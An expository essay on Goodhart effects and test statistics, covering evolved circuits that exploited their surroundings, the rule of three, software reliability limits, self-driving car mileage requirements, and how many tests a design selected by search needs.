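# Why testing misses extreme-case failures in optimized designs, and how much testing optimization demands

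## Tests, optimization and Goodhart effects

Engineers test a design in a limited number of conditions and infer that it will work in the others. How well this inference holds depends partly on how the design was chosen. When people settle on a design before testing it, good results are fairly direct evidence of good performance. The results are less direct evidence when a search, usually run by a computer program, tries many candidates and keeps the one that tests best. That design may do well on the tests for reasons that have little to do with its job, and it may be a kind of design that the tests were never suited to. Economists encountered a version of this problem in the 1970s, now known as Goodhart's law.

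### A circuit that passed its tests

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an electronic circuit designed by an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes to a population of candidate designs, scores each one, and gives the high scorers more offspring in the next generation. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use only a 10 × 10 corner of a reconfigurable chip, with no clock or outside components. To score each candidate, the apparatus configured the real chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, and computed a score from the difference between the average output voltages for the two pitches. After roughly 4,100 generations, the last stray spikes had disappeared from the output, and the final circuit looked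 perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then changed the circuit's surroundings. With a 60-watt bulb beside the chip, at 43.0 °C, the output for the higher tone dropped out for a small fraction of the time. With the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, at 23.5 °C, the lower tone produced stray pulses. He also loaded the best configuration into a different part of the same chip, and its score fell by about 7%. These faults were small, and he thought it unreasonable to expect more of a circuit that had evolved within only a 10-degree range. Still, anyone who relied on its earlier tests and installed it in a warm cabinet would have had a faulty tone detector.

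A *test* is a trial of a design under chosen conditions, with a measured result. An *operating condition* is a set of circumstances in which the design has to work, which for Thompson's circuit means a chip temperature together with an input tone. The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of those conditions in real use, so a circuit in a cabinet that passes 40 °C every summer afternoon has a different profile from one in a laboratory in Sussex. *Test coverage* is the share of a specified set, such as possible temperatures or circuit parts, that the tests include. The tests of Thompson's circuit covered temperatures from about 26 to 36 °C. Coverage of the circuit's parts is harder to state, because a parts list taken from the wiring diagram would have left out some cells that affect performance. Thompson found that cells with no connected path to the output still spoiled the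 performance when he held them at a constant value.

*Off-design performance* is how a design performs in conditions it wasn't optimized for. A *safety margin* is the distance between the load or condition the engineer expects and the one at which the design fails. At its usual temperature, the circuit gave the right output for any tone above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz, which left comfortable margins for the test tones of about 10.4 and 1.04 kHz. Warming or cooling the chip shifted both limits until one of the margins was gone.

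A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure and optimize in place of what they want. Thompson used a voltage difference as a proxy for reliable discrimination. He had to calibrate it because, without calibration, circuits that simply passed the input through to the output scored well enough to trap the search. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a search selects designs for a measured score. It can be measured by the number of candidates or by the number of *degrees of freedom*, the design variables that the optimizer may change independently. Thompson's search tested 50 candidates over 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 trials, though fewer were independent because each generation descended from the one before. The configuration had 1,800 binary settings. A *held-out test* is one whose content and results played no part in choosing the design. Unlike the ten tones, the light bulb was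 a held-out test.

### Three meanings of "extreme"

A design's failure in an "extreme" case can mean different things. The plainest is failure in a rare or harsh operating condition, such as heat, a violent storm or an overload. A design that a person drew by hand can fail there too. The remedy is at least easy to name: testing in that condition or leaving a margin for it.

A design can also be extreme, in the sense that it is unlike those on which engineers calibrated the test. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an example. Layzell tried to evolve oscillators, circuits whose output swings back and forth at a steady frequency, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Each circuit was scored on how strong its output was, how close its frequency was to the target and how steady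 that frequency was, over 20 samples that spanned 2 milliseconds. Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but on an oscilloscope their output was only a weak signal of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency wandered rapidly. Bird and Layzell think that these circuits were using the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio emissions from nearby computers, which held steady for long enough to earn a good score.

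Two milliseconds of output near 25 kHz is decent evidence that a circuit an engineer would draw is an oscillator. It is weaker evidence for the designs the search reached, because they could plausibly produce the same reading in other ways. Closing such gaps in a test one at a time is also hard. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports evolved circuits that met their fitness goal by aliasing, in which a fast signal sampled too seldom looks like a slower one. Layzell's apparatus contained a converter that prevented aliasing errors, but the search still found radio reception.

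Some of the real oscillators also had hidden dependencies. They stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope as a path to ground, so they worked only while the experimenter was measuring them. These designs were odd, but they failed under conditions as ordinary as an unplugged soldering iron, which no list of harsh conditions would have included.

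An optimized system can also create conditions that its tests did not cover. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the example of someone who measures the wind in a region, fits a model, and builds many windmills where the model predicts the most wind. The windmills slow the wind, so the model is no longer accurate. A single prototype on the same site could pass every test, because the wind does not slow this way until the other windmills are built. An operational profile drawn up beforehand would not include this condition.

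An *extreme-case failure* is one that appears only in rare or harsh operating conditions, including conditions the system itself creates, or only in designs unlike the ones engineers used to develop the test.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities, which depend on the institutions in place during data collection. Spurious correlations are a separate problem. Similarly, a test score can reliably indicate performance among the designs engineers used to calibrate it, but become unreliable when a search moves beyond those designs.

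Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant later wrote simple models of them, using G for the goal and M for the proxy. They define a *Goodhart effect* as what happens when optimization causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse.

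In the *regressional* mechanism, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for favorable noise, and the winner's true value is usually lower than its score. In the *causal* mechanism, someone raises the proxy without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters grades but the pupils learn nothing more. In the *adversarial* mechanism, a second party with its own aims learns what the proxy is and acts to score well on it, as when an aspiring basketball player lies about his height.

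The mechanism that matters most for the rest of the subject is *extremal Goodhart*, in which optimization moves the system outside the range where the proxy was known to track the goal. Height correlates with basketball ability among ordinary people. But *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens.

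One is a model too simple outside the observed range ("model insufficiency"). They write it as

M = G(s) + G′(s)

where s is the state of the system. They do not gloss G′, but it makes sense as the part of the relationship that the simplified model left out. Their example is a curve to which someone fits a low-degree polynomial, because the higher terms are small wherever there are data. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let a design have one variable d, let its real performance be G = d − 0.01d³, and let the engineers, who have only tested values of d up to 2, use the proxy M = d. The part left out is 0.01d³. Within the tested range it never exceeds 4% of the score, which ordinary scatter could easily hide. Real performance is best at a d of about 5.8, where it reaches 3.8. An optimizer that may go up to 10 will choose 10, for a score of 10 and a real performance of zero.

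The other is a change of regime, where the relationship itself differs from one region to the next:

G = M + x, where M ≤ a
G = M + y, where M > a

Here x and y are the gaps between goal and proxy on either side of a boundary a. The gap can change because the instrument becomes inaccurate. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so the damage at a given reading is worse than the old records suggest. The gap can also change because the world works differently across the boundary. Wind speed, for example, rises with height according to one rule in the lowest layer of the atmosphere and another above it.

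The two forms require different tests. When the model is too simple, more precise tests within the familiar range can in principle reveal the neglected term, because it has a small effect there. When the regime changes, tests below a will determine x but provide no information about y, no matter how many are run. Detecting the change requires testing above a or understanding the mechanism well enough to predict it.

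### What more search does

*Goodhart Taxonomy* contains a small model in which extra search first helps and then hurts. Every possible design has a proxy score and a goal value, which are correlated and each normally distributed around zero. The model excludes designs more than a certain distance from the centre as impossible. Search means drawing some designs at random and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The post doesn't specify numbers, so the results below use a correlation of 0.8 and a distance limit of 3.

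| Designs drawn | Median score of the winner | Goal value to expect at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

Up to about a hundred draws, proxy and goal improve together. After that, the score keeps rising slowly while the goal value falls, because the circle's highest-scoring point has a score of 3 and a goal value of 0. An endless search ends at that point, with a design no better than one picked at random. The correlation across a few hundred ordinary designs would still be close to 0.8, but the circle's boundary now determines which design wins.

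A second post by Garrabrant, *Optimization Amplifies*, is about how optimization makes rare outcomes likely. A single draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) exceeds 4 with a probability of about 0.003%. The post gives 0.006%, which is the chance of landing more than 4 from zero in either direction. If p is the probability for one draw, the best of N independent draws exceeds 4 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is about 27% for 10,000 draws, about 96% for 100,000, and nearly 100% for a million. The same calculation applies if "exceeds 4" stands for "has a quirk that inflates the score". An engineer who inspected a thousand random candidates would very probably never see the quirk, but a search for the highest score among a million would almost always select a candidate that has it, if the quirk is what produces the top scores.

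The effects of small errors in the target grow in the same way. In the post's example, numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a search picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers to choose from, the winner is near 1 in about 51% of cases and near 0 in the rest, and moving the target to 0.501 swaps the percentages. With 10,000 numbers, the winner is practically always near 1 for a target of 0.499 and near 0 for 0.501, so a difference of 0.002 that nobody would notice in a small trial determines the outcome.

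### Which distinctions matter for testing

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that one of the four mechanisms, the regressional one, is not a Goodhart effect. If seven-foot players are better on average than shorter ones, then height was an imperfect measure of ability before anyone selected on it, and selection does not make it worse. The post accepts "adversarial" as a category, but finds it extremely broad compared with the others and worth dividing further. In a reply, Manheim concedes that the 2018 paper left the adversarial category less clear than the others.

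The objection is largely right about the regressional case. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition supports it, since in their noise model a higher score still means a higher expected goal value. But whether this holds depends on the noise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results on what happens as selection narrows to an ever smaller top share of scores. In the benign regime, very large goal values are more common than very large errors in the score, and selection keeps helping. As large errors become relatively more common, the correlation between score and goal among the selected candidates falls towards zero, and further selection is useless. In the strong regime the correlation turns negative, and harder selection makes the expected outcome worse.

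*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case of the strong kind, in which the largest errors tend to fall on the designs with the least real value. Maximizing the score in this case also maximizes the error, and the goal value approaches zero. Within this family of cases, the goal value falls faster when very large errors are less common, so heavier tails are not always worse. The outcome also depends on which designs have the errors, which a tester rarely knows in advance.

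It therefore matters whether a proxy's top scorer is still the best choice but overrated, or is a bad choice. Overrating is a mild problem. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using a second proxy, whose error is independent of the first's, only to estimate the winner's true value. A held-out test does this, but it can fail against the extremal mechanism because a new test in the same conditions may share the old error. The evolved radio would probably have passed a second 2-millisecond reading on the same bench, and it took a different instrument to expose it.

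*Goodhart Taxonomy* observes that causal effects do not arise when one only picks among existing options, since choosing a design does not change how it performs on the test. They arise when the chosen system starts to act on its surroundings, so they call for a different kind of test, run at close to full scale. A tester of brackets or oscillators can mostly ignore adversarial effects, as long as no supplier or colleague stands to gain from the score.

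In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the regressional and extremal mechanisms to interpolation and extrapolation. They suggest, as a rule of thumb and without measurements, that the four mechanisms tend to appear in a rough order as optimization gets stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They also warn that the extremal kind may show no sign of trouble under weak optimization. This warning is better founded, because the sampling model above behaves this way. In that model, a team that checked its proxy by comparing searches of ten and a hundred designs would see the goal rise with the score, with no hint that the goal was already falling at a thousand.

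## What passing tests shows about a design fixed in advance

A design is easiest to judge when engineers settle it before testing, then test it in conditions drawn at random from its operational profile. The results then have no influence on the choice of design, and the tests resemble real use. Even so, the number of tests limits how much engineers can conclude from a perfect record.

### The rule of three

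Let p be the probability that the design fails in a condition drawn from the profile. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a design's failure rate, p, must be below 1 in 1,000. A design with p = 0.001 just misses this requirement and has slightly under a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests in a row. A worse design has a smaller chance. So if a design passes all 2,995, either it meets the requirement or it passed despite having less than a 5% chance of doing so. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that p is below 0.001.

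For any other required failure rate p, the number of tests n satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. Equivalently, after n passes and no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the requirements for both confidence levels, from 30 failure-free demands for a rate of 1 in 10 at 95% confidence to 460 million failure-free hours for a rate of 10^-8 per hour at 99%.

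The rule applies only to a design that engineers fixed before testing. If a search selected the design, engineers need to adjust the number of tests for the size of the search.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, distinguish this kind of confidence from the probability that the design is good. The 95% means that a design that misses the requirement would pass the tests at most 5% of the time. Turning it into a probability about this particular design requires a *prior*, which states how likely each failure rate was before testing. If every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely, the required number of tests is almost the same, 2,994. But that prior gives the design only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the requirement before testing, which is pessimistic for a design by competent engineers.

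A perfect record is also weak evidence of how far the design exceeds the requirement. A design that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 tests, and one that fails once in a million has a 99.7% chance.

### Requirements out of reach

In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, how long such testing would take for software on which lives depend. Their target was a failure probability of 10^-9 for a 10-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability of at least one within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/μ), where μ is the mean time to failure. Meeting the target therefore requires a μ of about 10^10 hours. A test that runs several copies at once and stops at the first failure takes, on average, μ divided by the number of copies.

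| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies of such a system. A test that stops at the first failure is also the shortest possible, and it carries a large risk of a wrong conclusion. Under the rule of three, the test must run three times as long, 3 × 10^10 hours, without a failure.

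Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year by a Bayesian argument. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) summarises their result that a system has only a 50:50 chance of surviving another t₀ hours after running for t₀ hours without failure. This follows if all failure rates are assumed equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. For the chance of failure in the next 10 hours to be 10^-9, t₀ has to be about 10^10 hours, the same figure as before.

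### Fixing faults and extrapolating

Developers typically run a program until it fails, fix the fault and run it again, and failures usually become rarer. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to this improvement to estimate the latest version's failure rate without testing that version from scratch.

Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. Over six successive versions of one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.00077, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A program that handles ten inputs a second must fail on fewer than 2.78 × 10^-15 of its inputs to meet the 10^-9 target. If the line is extended, it reaches that level after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, so the developers would wait about 340,000 years to find it. For the experiment's other five programs,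 the wait for the last fault ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that a trend seen over a handful of repairs continues for many more.

Following the trend takes disproportionately more testing long before that. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds by the 40th failure, after 6,380 seconds of testing. By the 130th failure, after 74,364 seconds, the estimate was 1,054 seconds. The total testing time had risen from 22 times the estimated mean time to failure to 70 times.

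Data that E. N. Adams published in 1984, from a large database of problem reports on IBM systems, help explain why. Adams sorted the faults in nine products into eight classes by how long each fault would take, on average, to appear in use. The distributions were strikingly similar, and in every product about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, each appearing about once in 5,000 years. The first two columns below are his figures for one product, as Littlewood reprints them. The other two follow from assuming that the product starts with 1,000 faults and that each is permanently removed the first time it causes a failure.

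| Mean time for one such fault to appear | Share of faults | Share of failures at the start | Share of failures after 1,000 months of use and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% | 6% |
| 1,600 years | 28.8% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% | 27% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% | 34% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% | 17% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% | 1% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% | 0% |
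| 19 months | 0.7% | 42.5% | 0% |

At the start the product fails about every five weeks, mostly because of 19 common faults. After 1,000 months of running, or ten months on a hundred machines, it fails about every 11 months. Repairs have removed nearly nine-tenths of the failures but only about 170 of the faults. About 830 faults remain, and more than four-fifths of future failures will come from hundreds of faults that each appear less than once in 150 years. Ten times as much testing would lengthen the interval between failures to about 51 months, less than a fivefold improvement.

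A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity, and the record from before the repair contains no information about that fault. Littlewood considers this the most serious objection to growth models for safety-critical software. His cautious remedy is to treat the repaired program as new and count only its failure-free running since the last change. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets a similar condition for self-driving vehicles: testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. The developers are then back to using the rule of three, and they have to restart the count after each repair.

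### Miles on the road

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. American drivers in 2013 had a fatality rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to Zhao and colleagues, the RAND method requires self-driving cars to go 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher. That figure again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^-8. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

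More miles are needed when the claim is more ambitious and the record includes deaths. RAND estimates that showing a fatality rate 20% below that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues note that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The road miles are less than a tenth of the smaller RAND figure.

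A fleet's total mileage also can't serve as n in the formula, because the calculation assumes one finished vehicle in unchanging conditions, while companies keep updating their cars and moving them into new cities. Some analysts look instead at the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues accept such trends as a planning tool but not as a basis for safety claims, since the trend may not continue. A similar objection applies to growth models. Bounding the rate of less serious events, such as crashes, takes fewer miles because they are more frequent, but it doesn't bound the rate of deaths.

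### A claim about one profile

All these failure rates are averages over the profile that supplied the tests. Suppose a design always fails in one condition, which makes up a millionth of the profile, and never fails otherwise. Three thousand tests have about a 0.3% chance of including that condition. The design will very probably pass them all, and the resulting claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 will be true. But a controller that handles ten demands a second will meet the condition about once a day, and at a site where the condition is constant, the device will never work. Random sampling needs about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of meeting the condition, though simulation methods that steer towards rare conditions can sometimes find it with far fewer.

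Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in future use must be identical to the one tested, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's operating records would not normally include that mode. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two input distributions are otherwise the same.

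Test results can still bound the failure rate when the new profile differs from the tested one. If the new profile makes no condition more than ten times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate can rise at most tenfold, and 2,995 passes still support a rate below 1 in 100. No such allowance covers the maintenance mode, because the tests never included it. To use the allowance, an engineer must therefore know which conditions the tests left out, and that can be hard to establish. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

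Long operating records can mislead in other ways. In one scenario that Ladkin and Littlewood discuss, a client offers logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, apparently enough to support a failure rate well below 10^-7 per hour. But what an operating system does can depend on everything that has happened since it started up, so one independent trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down, and the same sequence of inputs is unlikely to recur. Ladkin and Littlewood also require that someone noticed and recorded every failure, because a log with missing failures looks the same as a log of good performance.

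### Evidence from before the tests

Before testing a design, engineers usually know how carefully the team worked, which parts it has verified, and how similar products have behaved. Some industries rely heavily on such evidence. Littlewood cites a 1992 standard for aircraft software that prescribes development practices but sets no numerical limit on software errors, because methods for estimating them were not considered trustworthy enough. He accepts that good practice is necessary for very reliable software but finds no evidence that it is sufficient. Even extensive data on one development process would give only the average reliability of its products, and the next product could be worse than average.

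*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way to give such evidence limited weight. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, and when tests produce few or no failures the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. The conservative method asks for less. The assessor states a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the claim. To support a failure rate below p after n passes and no failures, where p is larger than ε, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where an inadequate design is hardest to expose. Solving Bayes' theorem for the number of passes that gives a probability c that the claim is true yields, for small failure rates,

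n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

The table applies this with c = 0.95 to two cases. For the earlier requirement of 1 in 1,000, the target is ten times stricter. For the cars, the target is to be a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues report the mileages for 90% and 10%.

| Confidence in the stricter target before testing | Passes needed for 1 in 1,000 | Fatality-free miles needed to match human drivers |
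|---|---|---|
| Rule of three, no prior | 2,995 | 275 million |
| 90% | 830 | 69 million |
| 50% | 3,270 | 273 million |
| 10% | 5,710 | 476 million |

Strong prior evidence cuts the testing needed to about a quarter. But an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs the tests only to raise that to 95%, so most of the final confidence comes from before the testing. For the cars, the assessor must already be 90% sure that they are a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could rest on a relatively simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means. An assessor who rejects that argument still needs hundreds of millions of miles of testing. The method also cannot support any rate lower than ε, however long the testing lasts.

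It can also carry some evidence over to a new city or software version. Suppose a car has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in one city, enough for the claim there. If the assessor is certain that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, no further miles are necessary. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the company needs about 19 million fatality-free miles in the second city if the assessor is 99% certain, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% certain. A fairly small doubt about whether the profile has changed can therefore require more testing than the original claim did.

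Observed failures make test results even harder to interpret. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If it fails once after a long run of successes, and the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further successes restores the assessor's 95% confidence.

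If the log records the failure as a false alarm, the least favourable prior can be one under which a sufficiently accurate monitor of this kind never raises false alarms. Under that prior, a single false alarm means the monitor is not accurate enough, and no number of later successes restores any confidence that it is. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that even a good monitor makes each kind of error with some minimum probability. An assessor with the vaguer log does not have this problem, and so reaches a more optimistic conclusion from less information, despite trying to be conservative.

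Salako and Muhammad also describe work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys vehicles in stages. Early stages limit the total risk, and safe operation in each stage supports a stronger prediction for the next. The company can therefore begin with less evidence, but the public bears some of the risk while the company gathers the rest of the evidence.

### Where the numbers are manageable

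Direct testing works for some systems because they need few test demands or only a modest failure rate. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has a computerised system that must shut down the reactor on demand. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, and Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of that size after the system was licensed. At the time of licensing, the tests were not representative of real demands, and the experts who weighed all the evidence would support a claim of only 1 failure in 1,000 demands. A review of the safety case for the whole plant showed that this was enough.

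Butler and Finelli accept an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but are quick to test. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for their 10^-9 target falls to 1.32 years. They doubt that the exception helps with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

Combining systems is another way to lower the failure rate, but it helps much less if they tend to fail on the same inputs. If three versions of a program each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10^12. Butler and Finelli point to an experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Inputs that are difficult for one team of programmers tend to be difficult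 for others.

Littlewood proposes a different combination, pairing a complex main system with a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the main system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the backup has a 1% chance of containing a fault, the pair fails on at most about 1 demand in a million. This assumes that whether the backup contains a fault is independent of whether the main system fails, which is easier to believe than that two programs fail independently. The 1% has to come from proof or expert judgement, because testing alone cannot show that a system has no faults.

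Fast computers have made much larger numbers of tests practical for small programs. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes an automated setup at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core. At that speed, one core takes about four hours to run the 4.61 million tests needed to show, with 99% confidence, that a failure rate is below 1 in a million. Software that must run continuously would need 4.61 million hours of testing, which Ashmore says stretches plausibility.

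The same setup could test some programs on every possible input. Three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags have about 134 million combinations, which 32 cores could test in under four hours. An exhaustive test doesn't depend on the operational profile, because it includes every input, however rare. It works only if the output depends on the current input alone and an automatic check can judge every result. The requirements also have to be correct, and the test hardware has to behave like the hardware in service.

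## How many more tests a design found by search needs

Passing 2,995 tests without a failure supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 only if engineers chose the design before seeing any results. This is much weaker evidence if a search tried a million designs and kept one because it passed. Even if every one of those designs had a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 50,000 would pass all 2,995 tests.

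The search may also select a bad design when good ones exist. Suppose that 10,000 of the million candidates never fail and the other 990,000 fail once in 1,000 demands. All the good ones pass, along with about 49,500 of the others. A design picked at random from those that passed has an 83% chance of missing the requirement.

### The union bound

Let N be the number of candidates, e the failure rate that the engineers will tolerate, and d the risk they accept of choosing a design that is worse than that. A candidate with a failure rate above e passes n independent tests with a probability of at most (1 − e)^n. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule that mathematicians call the *union bound*. Since at most N candidates are bad, the chance that any bad one passes is at most N(1 − e)^n. The engineers therefore need

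N(1 − e)^n ≤ d

For small e, the number of tests is therefore

n ≈ (ln N + ln(1/d)) / e

With N = 1 and d = 0.05, this reduces to the rule of three. The table uses e = 0.001 and d = 0.05.

| Candidates | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 5,296 |
| 1,000 | 9,899 |
| 1 million | 16,803 |
| 1 billion | 23,708 |

Doubling the number of candidates adds about 693 tests to the requirement. A design picked from a million candidates needs less than six times as much testing as a single fixed design, a small increase for so large a search. But if engineers run only 2,995 tests on a million candidates, they can claim only that the failure rate of the one they pick is below about 1 in 179.

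The bound holds however the search chooses among the designs that pass. Even if it keeps the lightest, and light designs tend to be bad, the risk of choosing a bad design is at most 5%, because there is at least a 95% chance that no bad candidate passed. The bound also holds if the candidates share the same test conditions and tend to fail together.

The formula comes from learning theory, which studies when a program can generalize from examples. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth showed that an efficient method for finding a nearly shortest rule that fits any set of observations is also an efficient way to learn to predict new observations well. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, by Kearns and Vazirani, proves a version of this result using the argument above, with rules in place of designs and wrong predictions in place of failures. Short rules are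 safer because there are fewer of them. At most 2^k designs have a description k bits long, so each extra bit doubles N and requires another 693 tests.

Many searches end with a design that passes nearly all its tests, and justifying such a design takes many more tests than justifying one that passes them all. The chapter gives a rough bound on the number needed when the design's failure rate in testing is at most half the tolerated rate. For a design chosen from a million candidates and allowed to fail 1 test in 2,000, the bound is about 269,000 tests. A sharper standard inequality reduces this to about 110,000.

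Engineers can avoid the larger test counts by freezing the winner and giving it 2,995 held-out tests, since N is then 1. If they send ten finalists to the held-out tests and take one that passes, N is 10. However, in the example with 10,000 good designs, a winner chosen using 2,995 tests would have a 79% chance of failing at least one of the next 2,995. If it failed, the engineers would have to change the design or pick another.

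### Testing, repairing and testing again

The calculation so far assumes that developers could have listed every candidate before testing. If they change the design in response to failures, each new candidate depends on the earlier test results. N then has to count every design they could have reached under any test results, even though they never built most of them.

If the developers, or an optimizer, see the result of each of n tests, the 2^n possible patterns of passes and failures could lead to as many as 2^n designs. With N = 2^n, the left side of the inequality becomes (2(1 − e))^n. For any e below one half, this is greater than 1 and grows with n, so the bound is useless for any failure rate an engineer would accept, however many tests there are.

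Kearns and Vazirani describe a rule that stores every example in a table and gives an arbitrary answer to everything else. A controller built this way would pass every test in its table, however many there were, and could fail in every other condition. Programmers move toward such a design without intending to when they add a special case after each failed test.

Less detailed feedback reduces the number of designs that developers can reach. Suppose they may revise a design ten times and run the same n tests each time. If they learn only that a version failed somewhere, every new attempt follows the same history of failures, so they can reach 11 designs in total. If they also learn how many tests each version failed, there are about n possible reports each time.

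| What developers learn after each failure | Designs within reach after ten revisions | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| That the design failed | 11 | 5,391 |
| How many tests it failed | about n^10 | about 120,000 |
| Which tests it failed | up to 2^(10n) | no number is enough |

Developers can also draw new test conditions for each version, which lets them study every failure in full. But running 2,995 fresh tests after each repair isn't enough. If 11 successive versions each fail once in 1,000 demands, there is a 43% chance that at least one of them passes its own tests. To keep that chance at 5%, each version needs 5,391 fresh tests, or up to 59,301 for all 11. The total of 59,301 is about half as many as developers need if they reuse one set of tests and learn the number of failures each time.

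### Reusing held-out data

Machine learning developers often set data aside for testing and then consult it many times. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated how this can go wrong using 20,000 data points, half for training and half held out for testing. Each point had 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was larger than one standard deviation in both. A classifier that added up 500 of these attributes, each given the sign of its correlation, scored over 63% on the held-out data.

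About one attribute in 20, or about 500 in all, meets both conditions by chance. Their correlations with the label in the held-out half average only about 0.015, but together they raise the score to 63%. The analyst had used the held-out data only to check attributes one at a time, which looks harmless.

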